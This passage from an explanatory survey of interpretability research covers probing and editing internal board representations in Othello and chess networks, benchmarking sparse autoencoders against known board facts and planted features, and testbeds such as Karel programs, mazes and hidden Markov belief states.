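Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, including one with a single layer and a single attention head that still predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes could read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of larger ones, but edits had no comparable effect on their predictions. The researchers conclude that these networks encode the board without using it. That conclusion may be too strong, because if an edit changes the output of the only layer, all that remains is to convert that output into scores. The network could still have used the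 board earlier, inside the layer. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized model.

Baldwin's results with whole-board edits also point to the middle of the network. He calculated an entire activation vector from the board of a different game and replaced the original with it. Across roughly 28,000 such swaps, the network gave the least probability to illegal moves when he made the swap after layer 4 or 5. The edits therefore worked best slightly earlier than layer 6, where probes read the board most accurately.

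Late in the game, the network may predict legal moves without first working out the full board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the first at which the network's top predictions were all legal. From around move 30, the predictions sometimes became legal at an earlier layer than the board became readable, and this was more common towards the end of the game. The same happened when they checked only the squares that made each move legal. Few squares are empty by then and most of those are playable, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the network's internal board late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. They therefore suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves.

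This matters for the claim that the network has a "world model", an internal representation of the state of the world behind its data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, call such a representation causally complete if it determines the network's entire output, and distinguish this from determining just one aspect, such as which moves are legal. They allow the match to be approximate, and say a network may combine a world model with shortcuts. In their view, Othello-GPT does this, so its board representation explains only part of its behaviour.

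### Neurons that follow board rules

The edits show that changing the board changes the predicted moves, but they don't show how the network computes the moves from the board. To find out, Singh and colleagues examined its neurons, the 2,048 hidden units in each layer's feed-forward network. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation using a branching series of up to four yes-or-no questions. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs just flipped.

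Researchers can read the branches that lead to high activation as rules. For example, they can search for neurons that respond when C1 is empty, D2 holds an opponent's disc and E3 holds one of the player's own. C1 is then a legal move because the three squares lie along a diagonal. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

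To check that the network uses these neurons as the rules suggest, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described ones with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons instead, accuracy fell sharply, especially for neurons in the sixth and seventh layers.

They then tried a more specific test. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of three squares that would make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They picked one pattern at random and zeroed the neurons that responded to it. If the rules are right, this should hurt the network when the chosen pattern makes the move legal, and do much less harm when only the other pattern does.

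| Effect of removing the neurons, for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 | Chosen pattern makes the move legal | Other pattern makes it legal |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases where it falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases where it falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The effect is specific to the chosen pattern, as the rules predict. The ratio is about ten to one for the most extreme falls but only two to one for the average fall. The effect is also incomplete, since in about two-thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability even without the neurons that supposedly detected it. Over all 60 squares the contrast was weaker, because removing neurons for squares near the centre had less specific effects. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms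 that their trees miss. The trees are limited to four questions, and each describes a single neuron, so they cannot capture a calculation spread across several.

Singh and colleagues offer their map of neurons and rules as a benchmark for other methods, including sparse autoencoders. The map is weaker ground truth than the board because its rules are hypotheses that the researchers fitted to the network's activations, whereas a program computes the board independently of the network.

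### One list of moves, two boards

A list of moves determines the board only if the rules are also known. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, a player who traps a line of three discs turns over only the two at the ends. The same list of moves can then be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

Here too, the correct prediction is known, even when it is impossible to tell from the moves which game is in progress. The correct probabilities are an average of those for the two games, weighted by how likely each game is. Suppose that both games are equally likely, that standard Othello allows four moves, and that the variant allows five. A move that is legal in both should have probability ½ × ¼ + ½ × ⅕ = 0.225. A move that is legal only in the standard game should have 0.125, and one that is legal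 only in the variant 0.1. Every network scored above 0.98 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the correct probabilities and 0 is an equal spread over the whole board.

Chawla and colleagues then edited the boards using Nanda and colleagues' method. Probes trained on one game worked almost as well for editing the other. This was true even for a more distant variant, in which players remove trapped discs from the board and the two games' probe directions were only moderately similar. They also found a direction in the middle layers that influenced which game's rules the network applied to an ambiguous list of moves. They edited the board at all eight layers at once and did not fully tune the strength of the edits, so these edits provide little evidence about which layers matter.

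In another experiment, the two games had identical rules, but one used a scrambled vocabulary, so each square had a different token in each game. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. The network had learned the same arrangement for both games, but along different directions. As with "mine" and "yours", a researcher who compared the directions in only one way would have missed the shared arrangement.

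Other architectures also learn the board, as Yuan and Søgaard found with seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025).

### Boards that no game can reach

No game can reach the edited board in the worked example. It has five discs, so exactly one move would have been played. Any opening move turns over one white disc and leaves four black discs and one white, but the edit to E4 leaves three black and two white.

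The rules of Othello still determine exactly which moves are legal on this unreachable board, as they do for any arrangement of discs. But the network was never trained on such a board. If a board is reachable, some other list of moves leads to it, and training rewarded the network for predicting legal moves there. Researchers can also run that list through the network and compare the edited run with the unedited one, as Hazineh and colleagues did. No list of moves leads to an unreachable board, so a correct answer there requires the network to extend the rules beyond the cases it learned from, which nobody trained it to do.

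A failure on these boards would therefore be hard to interpret, because the network might use its board representation in every real game and still behave arbitrarily when the representation takes on an impossible value. Success is more informative, because it counts against the many procedures that match the rules only on reachable boards. A table that listed the legal moves for each whole board position, for example, would have no entry for an impossible one. Partly for this reason, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing causal claims on activations that no input produces. The average of 0.06 errors on unreachable boards is good evidence that the network does not rely on such a table.

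It is weaker evidence that the network has learned the game in general. Li and colleagues describe the unreachable boards as far from anything in the training data, but a move's legality depends on one line of squares at a time. In the example, E6 is legal because E5 holds an opponent's disc and E4 one of the player's own, a pattern that is common in ordinary games. A large collection of neurons like those that Singh and colleagues found, each checking a few squares, could handle most impossible boards without a procedure that covers every board. A harder test would use boards whose individual lines are also rare or absent in training.

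*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) reaches a similarly limited conclusion about the edits. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng had cited the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models, and connected this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. According to the paper, the edits, including those to unreachable boards, support the claim that the network learned a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, and calling that representation a world model doesn't extend the claim.

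Even when the altered board is reachable, the moves given to the network lead to a different board. The earlier positions in the sequence still hold information about the original board while the last position holds the altered one, which never happens in a real game. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. Both of Li and colleagues' sets of boards may therefore test the network under unfamiliar conditions, which could help explain why the unreachable boards did not produce more errors than the reachable ones.

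## Chess: exact positions, inferred player strength and learned features

As in Othello, the list of moves in a chess game determines the whole position, and a short program can list the legal moves. Chess also has millions of recorded games between people, whose moves depend on their skill as well as on the rules. A network trained on these games may therefore estimate the players' strength, which the rules don't determine. Chess has twelve kinds of piece, so it provides a long list of facts about the board, which researchers use to grade the features that sparse autoencoders find.

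### Asking for the position by prompt

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) proposed chess partly because, with a suitable notation, researchers can test what a network has tracked about the position without training a probe. Each move is written as a starting square followed by a destination, with one token per square, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 becomes "f1 b5". If a researcher supplies the moves of a game followed by "f1", the network's next token is a destination for whichever piece is on f1.

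For example, after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White's bishop on f1 can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network predicts g1, it has probably misidentified the piece, since bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it has probably missed the white pawn there. Toshniwal and colleagues also added piece letters to a random 15 per cent of moves in training. They could then end a prompt with "N", for knight, and check whether the network predicted a square with a knight on it, here b1 or f3.

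Toshniwal and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 games and tested it on 1,000 positions, each at least 51 moves into a game. When prompted with the type of piece the player moved next, the network always output a correct square for that type. For other types, it did so 99.6 per cent of the time. Its destinations were legal in 97.0 per cent of cases for the piece the player moved, but in 93.1 per cent for other pieces that could have moved. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this drop to the training games, in which people choose moves that serve a purpose.

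If a network is trained on human chess games, rather than random games like those used to train Othello-GPT, the rules determine only which moves should have zero probability. The network may give a legal move a low probability because it represents the position incorrectly or because the move is bad.

### Deleting a piece

Prompts show what a network predicts, but not where it stores the position or whether it uses what it stores. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, investigated this by editing a chess network's activations. Earlier researchers had successfully edited Othello networks trained on random games, but had poor results with one trained on about 133,000 human games. Karvonen suspected that 133,000 games were too few, and trained the chess network on 16 million games from the chess site Lichess.

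He trained one network with 8 layers and another with 16 to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The 8-layer network's moves were legal 99.6 per cent of the time, and the 16-layer network's 99.8 per cent. He also checked 100 model-generated games for memorisation, and by the tenth turn each one differed from every game in the training data.

Karvonen then trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of twelve kinds of piece, labelled relative to the player about to move, as in Othello. The best probes were 99.6 per cent accurate on the 16-layer network and 99.1 per cent on the 8-layer one. Probes on networks with random weights reached about 75 per cent.

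For each edit, he found a piece the network was about to move, such as a white pawn going from c2 to c3. He subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers, without changing the written moves. He then sampled five moves from the edited network and checked whether they were legal on a board without that pawn.

Across 5,000 positions, 92.0 per cent of the edited 16-layer network's moves were legal on the altered board. Without the edit, only 40.5 per cent were legal, and the illegal moves were usually moves of the missing piece. The edit raised the 8-layer network's share of legal moves from 41.0 to 90.4 per cent.

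The edit did more than stop the network from moving the deleted pawn, although that alone could produce much of the improvement, because most moves by other pieces are legal whether or not the pawn is there. The edited 16-layer network's moves were legal 92.0 per cent of the time on the altered board but only 85.4 per cent of the time on the original board, so at least 6.6 per cent were legal only on the altered board. In Karvonen's example, a queen on d3 can move to c2 once the pawn is gone. The unedited network almost never makes such moves, since 99.9 per cent of its moves are legal on the original board.

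The test is still less complete than the Othello test, which scores the entire set of legal moves. The five sampled moves are mostly ones to which the network assigns high probability, so if the deletion makes an unattractive move legal, the test will rarely show whether the network treats it as legal.

Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer network. The middle layers worked best, as they did in Othello-GPT. Editing the fifth layer achieved 85.5 per cent. Editing the last layer achieved 42.5 per cent, hardly better than no edit, and editing the first achieved 7.7 per cent, far worse than no edit.

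The edits also had side effects. After one deletion, the probe's reading of the other pawns became less distinct. When Karvonen searched for a separate edit strength for each position, he found one that produced legal moves about 98 per cent of the time. This search used the rules to pick out successful attempts, so 98 per cent is an upper bound on the method's success rate. The result still suggests that many of the failures came from the wrong strength, not the wrong direction.

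### Evidence against a reliable board

A network that nearly always makes legal moves in ordinary games can still break the rules in other positions. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and had each play Black against programs that made only legal moves but were designed to provoke an illegal reply. The most effective program chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against a network trained in the usual way on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 97.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 67.3 per cent for random moves. All 24 networks made some illegal moves.

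Another program chose the moves that made a board probe's reading least accurate. If the network used the board that the probe read, these moves should have been especially likely to cause illegal replies. But for all twelve networks trained on random games, they caused illegal replies less often than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the probed board has no causal effect on the predictions.

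Their probes read the last layer, however, which considerably weakens the conclusion. In both Othello-GPT and Karvonen's network, edits to the last layer had little or no effect, although edits to earlier layers worked well. A network may use its board representation in the middle layers and leave a readable copy in the last layer that no longer affects its moves. The provoked errors are much stronger evidence because they don't depend on a probe. They show that whatever these networks use to choose moves fails in positions that legal play can reach.

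### Changing how well the network plays

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three points in every four games. Karvonen's networks received only the moves, but knowing the players' ratings would help predict the next move, since weak players make different moves from strong ones.

Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was 90.5 per cent accurate on the 16-layer network, compared with 69.3 per cent on a network with random weights. He then made a skill vector by subtracting the average activations over 2,000 games by weak players from the average over 2,000 games by strong players, the same method that produced the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. Adding the skill vector to the activations should make the network play better, and subtracting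 it should make the network play worse.

He tested this in 5,000 games per condition against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which he estimates at about 1300 Elo. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the network's score as a percentage, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Network and start | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
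|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

After random openings, the vector raised the 16-layer network's score by a factor of 2.6, probably because random moves look like weak players' moves and lead the network to predict more weak moves. In support of this, the probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. The vector had less to correct in games from the normal start. Karvonen suggests that the network was already playing close to its limit there, because the average rating in its training data was higher than its own playing strength.

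The rules of chess give an exact right answer for edits to the board, but not for edits to the network's estimate of the players' strength. If a researcher deletes the pawn on c2, the rules determine whether each later move is legal. No rule determines which move the network should choose when a researcher makes it treat the players as strong, because strong players choose different moves in the same position and all of them sometimes blunder. The network infers their strength statistically from the moves so far, and nobody has calculated how much changing that estimate should change the probabilities of the next move.

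The rise in the score is therefore good evidence that the vector improves play. It is weaker evidence that the vector changes only an estimate of player strength, because anything that improved the network's choice of moves would raise the score. The fall after subtraction is even more ambiguous, because damage to the network would also lower the score. To check for severe damage, Karvonen confirmed that over 98 per cent of moves were still legal.

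We also do not know how large the improvement should have been. The 69.6 per cent from the normal start cannot be used as a target for games with random openings, because 20 random moves can leave either side in a lost position. For common positions, a researcher could compare the edited network's probabilities with how often strong players chose each move. But those frequencies would be estimates from a sample of players, and they would be unavailable for random openings that hardly any strong player has faced.

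### Grading learned features against the board

Probes can only find properties that a researcher has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns its own set of features, and rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of one feature on this input, and b is a constant vector. Most strengths are zero on any given input. Researchers can make edits by changing the strengths, for example by setting one to zero to remove whatever that feature represents. For ordinary text, though, nobody has a list of the features that a good autoencoder should find.

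Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used board games to supply part of such a list. That part contains 768 facts for chess, of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each kind of piece on each square, and 128 facts for Othello. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on activations from the sixth layer and graded them with two scores.

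Coverage measures whether single features match single facts. A feature counts as "on" when its strength exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. Its precision for a fact is the share of the positions where it is on in which the fact is true. Its recall is the share of the positions where the fact is true in which it is on. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

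For each fact, Karvonen and colleagues take the highest F1 score that any feature achieves. Coverage is the average of these scores, so it equals 1 if every fact has a feature that matches it perfectly.

Board reconstruction measures whether the features together reveal the position. Using 1,000 games, the researchers find every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for some fact. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a fact is true whenever at least one of its high-precision features is on. They calculate the F1 score of the whole predicted board, ignoring empty squares, and average it over positions.

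An autoencoder can score well on board reconstruction and badly on coverage. Suppose that a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions, and that five features each respond to a different 20 of them and to nothing else. Each feature has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.2, so its F1 score is 0.33, and the knight on f3 contributes 0.33 to coverage. But together the five features identify the knight in all 100 positions, so it is reconstructed correctly every time.

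The results of Karvonen and colleagues show a similar difference:

| Best result | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The features contain most of the information about the board, but they usually don't divide it into one fact per feature. The researchers chose the list of facts, and the network may use other units, such as common arrangements of several pieces, so this mismatch is not necessarily a fault in the autoencoders. The researchers also found features for pins and for threats by a rook against a queen. But the linear probes show that the activations contain information about single squares that the autoencoders miss.

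The scores also showed differences that older measures had missed. Doubling the number of features from 4,096 to 8,192 made no difference to how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations for a given number of active features, but it improved both board scores. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a new training method called p-annealing. Ordinary training penalises the sum of the feature strengths, whereas p-annealing raises each strength to the power p before summing and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. The penalty for a feature with strength 10 is ten times that for a feature with strength 1 when p = 1, but only 1.6 times when p = 0.2, so the penalty comes to depend more on how many features are active and less on how strong they are. With p-annealing, a standard autoencoder achieved about the same coverage as a gated one, which decides separately which features are on and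 how strong they are, and which needs more computation.

### What a high score leaves open about editing

A perfect coverage score would not show that the features are useful for editing the network. Both scores depend only on when a feature is on, so, like a probe, they can't show whether the network uses the information the feature carries. They also don't test the direction d that an edit would add or remove. Two autoencoders whose features turn on in exactly the same positions would get identical scores, even if the features had different directions.

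Features can also be redundant. If three active features all indicate a knight on f3, switching one off leaves the other two. Even switching off all three may leave the knight in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. An autoencoder can score high on board reconstruction despite both problems. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure how useful the features are for later tasks. A direct test would delete a piece using the features alone and count the model's legal moves, as Karvonen did with probes.

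In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) applied eight kinds of autoencoder to Othello-GPT to see whether their features could help detect illegal moves. With the usual settings, the average number of active features ranged from about 33 to 1,808, which would have made comparisons hard to interpret. They therefore selected versions with roughly 220 active features each, but board reconstruction still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94.

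Their detector measures how far the activations move between one turn and the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it scored the illegal move higher about 68 per cent of the time using raw activations, and about 75 per cent using features from a gated autoencoder. This is a correlation, and Cao and colleagues leave to future work whether pushing the activations in a particular direction would make the network play illegal moves.

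### Activations with planted features

Researchers can read facts about the game from the board, but they can't tell from it which features the network uses to represent those facts. To work with known features, they can generate artificial activations without a network. They choose a direction for each feature, pick at random which features are active and how strongly, and add up the active directions, each scaled by its strength. They give an autoencoder only the sums and check whether it recovers the directions.

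This work builds on the toy models of superposition that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Later datasets added more structure. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for example, the features belong to groups, and each artificial activation combines several features from one group, so features in the same group tend to occur together, as related concepts do in text.

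Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that most such datasets were too small and too different from one another for comparing methods. Their own dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. A feature with strength 5 therefore adds about 0.75 to the reading along its neighbour's direction, even when the neighbour is inactive. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

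The researchers trained five kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 features each, fewer than the number of planted features, because they expect autoencoders for real language models to have too few features as well. They paired each learned feature with the planted feature whose direction was most similar, and calculated how well one predicted when the other was active. The best F1 score was about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common planted features, so most of the information the autoencoders missed was available in the activations.

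Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the planted features best, even though their reconstructions were relatively poor. They must reconstruct the activations from their first 128 features alone, then from the first 512, and so on, which encourages them to put general features first. Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose features one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation. Their reconstructions were the most accurate, but they did badly at recovering the planted features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's reconstructions improved while its recovery got worse, so without planted features to check against, the researchers would have seen only the improvement.

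The features in this dataset are linear directions by construction, which is the case sparse autoencoders are designed for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat it as a minimum test. A method that fails here is unlikely to work on a real language model. Success is weaker evidence about real models, because nobody knows how many features they have, how strongly those features overlap, or whether they are all linear.

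Planted features also can't show whether an edit works, because there is no network to turn the altered activations into a prediction. Researchers can still use planted features to check scores that involve editing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) does this for two scores common in work on language models. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a probe that has learned a misleading association, for example that all doctors are men. It then removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the features most important to one probe and measures whether that probe's performance drops more than that of other probes.

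On the artificial data, autoencoders that had recovered the planted features better tended to score worse on Spurious Correlation Removal when the test removed many features at once. Chanin also followed autoencoders as they trained on activations from Gemma 2, a real language model. When the test removed 500 features, both scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. This result is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on how realistic the artificial data is. Chanin recommends against using either score.

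### Whether the rankings agree

In experiments with both board games and planted features, linear probes with the correct labels do better than autoencoders, and accurate reconstruction of the activations is an unreliable guide to feature quality. The results are less consistent between the two on which autoencoder is best.

The clearest comparison involves the Matryoshka design, which did best on the planted features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests but showed no such advantage on chess. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports tests on the chess network using coverage and board reconstruction. With up to about 150 active features, Matryoshka autoencoders did about as well as standard, p-annealed, gated and TopK autoencoders (TopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features). With more active features, they did somewhat worse.

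One possible reason is that Matryoshka training favours general features over specific ones, which should help when most of the planted features form hierarchies. The list of chess facts has no such structure, since a knight on f3 is not a special case of any other fact on the list. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders kept their lead with deeper hierarchies, but this doesn't show whether they would keep it without any hierarchy. The chess network also has only 512 dimensions, so 150 active features may be too many for a fair test of a method meant to find a few.

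Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that their ranking matches results from real language models, where Matryoshka autoencoders also score well despite poor reconstruction. This match is a reason to trust the planted data over the chess scores when choosing an autoencoder, but only to the extent that the language-model scores are reliable. Chanin's later audit found that most of those scores could not consistently separate similar autoencoders.

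## Gridworlds, mazes and hidden Markov processes

Testbeds other than board games can also have a known state. In a gridworld, an interpreter can run a program and report the state after every command. The model's input can contain an entire maze. In a hidden Markov process, the text doesn't determine the state, but a formula gives the exact probability of each possible state and next token.

### A robot that follows commands

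Karel is a teaching language from the 1970s in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses a version with an 8 × 8 grid containing obstacles and markers. It has five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. There are no loops or conditions, so each command produces exactly one new state.

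The training data came from 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands, each run on five random grids. Each training text contained the five starting grids, the five final grids and then the program, but not the intermediate states. A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict the next token in these texts. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of 10,000 new sets of grids.

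As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard ran the commands it had written so far and recorded the robot's direction, its position relative to its starting square, and whether it faced an obstacle. They then trained probes to read these three facts from the model's activations, averaged over all layers. The combined accuracy was 63.2 per cent for a linear probe and 82.3 per cent for the largest non-linear one.

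The probe may have done some of the calculation itself. If the activations contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands, a non-linear probe trained on the correct states could learn what each command does and calculate the robot's position from the list. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands. They kept the programs and the recorded activations, reran the programs under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict the new states. If the activations contain only the grids and the commands, the new states should be about as easy to predict as the old ones.

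In the "flip" version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, every command changes meaning: "turn right" moves the robot forward, "turn left" and "pick up marker" turn it right, and "move" and "put down marker" turn it left. For example, suppose a robot faces north with nothing in its way and runs the program "move, turn right, move". Under the original meanings, it ends up one square north and one square east of its start, facing east. Under the flip meanings, it ends up one square north and one square west, facing west. Under the adversarial meanings, it turns left, moves, and turns left again, so it ends up one square west, facing south.

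| Accuracy for the current state (%) | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Smaller non-linear probe | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Larger non-linear probe | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain more than a list of commands. The evidence is weaker than it may look from the table. The flip meanings are the fairer comparison because they are just as easy to follow as the original ones, but the gap for the larger non-linear probe is only 1.7 points. One would expect a small gap even if the model does track the robot, because the flip state is often a mirror image of the original and a probe can learn to reflect it. The adversarial gaps are larger, but under those meanings four of the five commands turn the robot, compared with two originally, so its direction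 is harder to work out from a list of commands.

The model's input also includes the final grids, which come from running the program with the original meanings. If the activations only carried over the robot's final position from these grids, that would help the original probes even if the model never followed the program step by step.

Jin and Rinard call their control an intervention, but it changes the probe's labels, not the activations, so it can't show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. A researcher could test this by editing the activations to represent the robot facing north instead of east, then running the rest of the program from that state to see whether it still reaches the final grids. The test would have to accept any program that works, because different programs can produce the same grid.

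### Adding and removing passages in a maze

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited the activations of transformers they had trained on mazes without loops, where only one route leads from the start to the target. The input lists the maze's passages in random order, each as a pair of neighbouring cells followed by a semicolon, and then gives the start and the target. The model writes the route cell by cell. If a researcher adds or removes a passage, an ordinary search program can find the new correct route.

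The study used two six-layer models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes. To represent the order of tokens, Stan uses a separate learned vector for each position, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens.

Spies and colleagues looked for where the models store the passages, starting with attention in the first layer. In a passage such as "(4,4) <--> (4,5) ;", the two cells are three tokens and one token before the semicolon. Three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from the semicolon to these cells, which suggests that the heads combine the two ends of a passage into one vector.

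Spies and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after this layer. Comparing mazes with and without a particular passage did not always isolate the right feature, because adding a passage can change the route, which also changes the features related to the route. So for each passage they trained a decision tree that used the features at a semicolon to predict whether the passage was present. One feature was almost always enough in Terry, while the trees for Stan used two, one specific to the passage and one shared by all passages. As a further check, they replaced the outputs of the attention heads with their averages from mazes without the passage, and the features the trees had picked out changed as expected.

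To add a passage, the researchers set its feature to its highest value in a small sample, and did so at every semicolon because a passage that isn't in the input has no semicolon of its own. To remove a passage, they set its feature to zero. Removing a passage from a connected maze without loops would split the maze in two, so the removal tests used inputs with an extra passage. An edit succeeded if the model behaved as though the passage had been added or removed.

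In Stan, adding a passage worked in 35 per cent of cases and removing one never worked. The failed removals are weak evidence about removal itself, because Stan could not solve the mazes used to test it even before the intervention. Those mazes had an additional passage, which made the input longer than any Stan had seen in training, and Stan's learned position vectors did not generalise to longer inputs.

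The comparison between adding and removing therefore depends on Terry, in which adding also tended to work better. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on signs that a passage is present than on signs that it is absent. But the two kinds of edit also differed in strength. A fully connected 5 × 5 maze has 24 passages, so adding one writes its feature into 24 places, while removing one clears it from a single place. Later layers may also read the removed passage again from the input text, much as Othello-GPT restored a disc that researchers had recoloured.

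The successful additions in Stan are more informative than the failed removals. Stan failed when the text described an additional passage, but it could sometimes find the right route when researchers switched on the feature for that passage instead. The part of the network that finds the route can therefore, at least sometimes, handle more passages than the training mazes contained, which testing with text alone would not have shown.

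### Calculating an ideal predictor's beliefs

A hidden Markov process is always in one of several states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a next state, and the current state determines the probability of each combination of token and next state. An observer who sees only the tokens can do no better than track the probability of each state given the tokens so far. These probabilities are called the belief state.

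*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats the pattern "0, 1, random". The process emits 0 in state S₀ and moves to S₁, where it emits 1 and moves to S_R. There it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S₀.

Let p₀, p₁ and p_R be the observer's probabilities for the three states. A 0 can come about in two ways. Either the process was in S₀ and has moved to S₁, which has probability p₀, or it was in S_R and has moved to S₀, which has probability p_R/2. The total probability of a 0 is therefore p₀ + p_R/2. After a 0, Bayes' rule says to divide the probability of each possibility by this total:

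(p₀, p₁, p_R) → (p_R/2, p₀, 0) / (p₀ + p_R/2).

The same reasoning for a 1 gives

(p₀, p₁, p_R) → (p_R/2, 0, p₁) / (p₁ + p_R/2).

Before any tokens arrive, each state has probability 1/3, so the probability of a 0 is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. If a 0 arrives, the new belief is (1/6, 1/3, 0) divided by 1/2, which is (1/3, 2/3, 0). The probability that the next token is also 0 is now 1/3. If a second 0 arrives, the process must be in S₁, and the next token is certain to be 1. Whatever the sequence, the observer can only ever have one of seven beliefs:

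| Tokens seen | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For any hidden Markov process, the update is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and x is the token that arrives. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying ηT⁽ˣ⁾ by **1**, a column of ones, adds up its entries. The denominator is the probability of x, so the same calculation gives both the new belief and the best possible prediction.

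Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is also a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The seven beliefs above are the three corners, the centre, two points on the edge between S₀ and S₁, and one on the edge between S₀ and S_R. If a network stores these beliefs linearly, a linear map should take its activations after every sequence of tokens to the correct point in the triangle.

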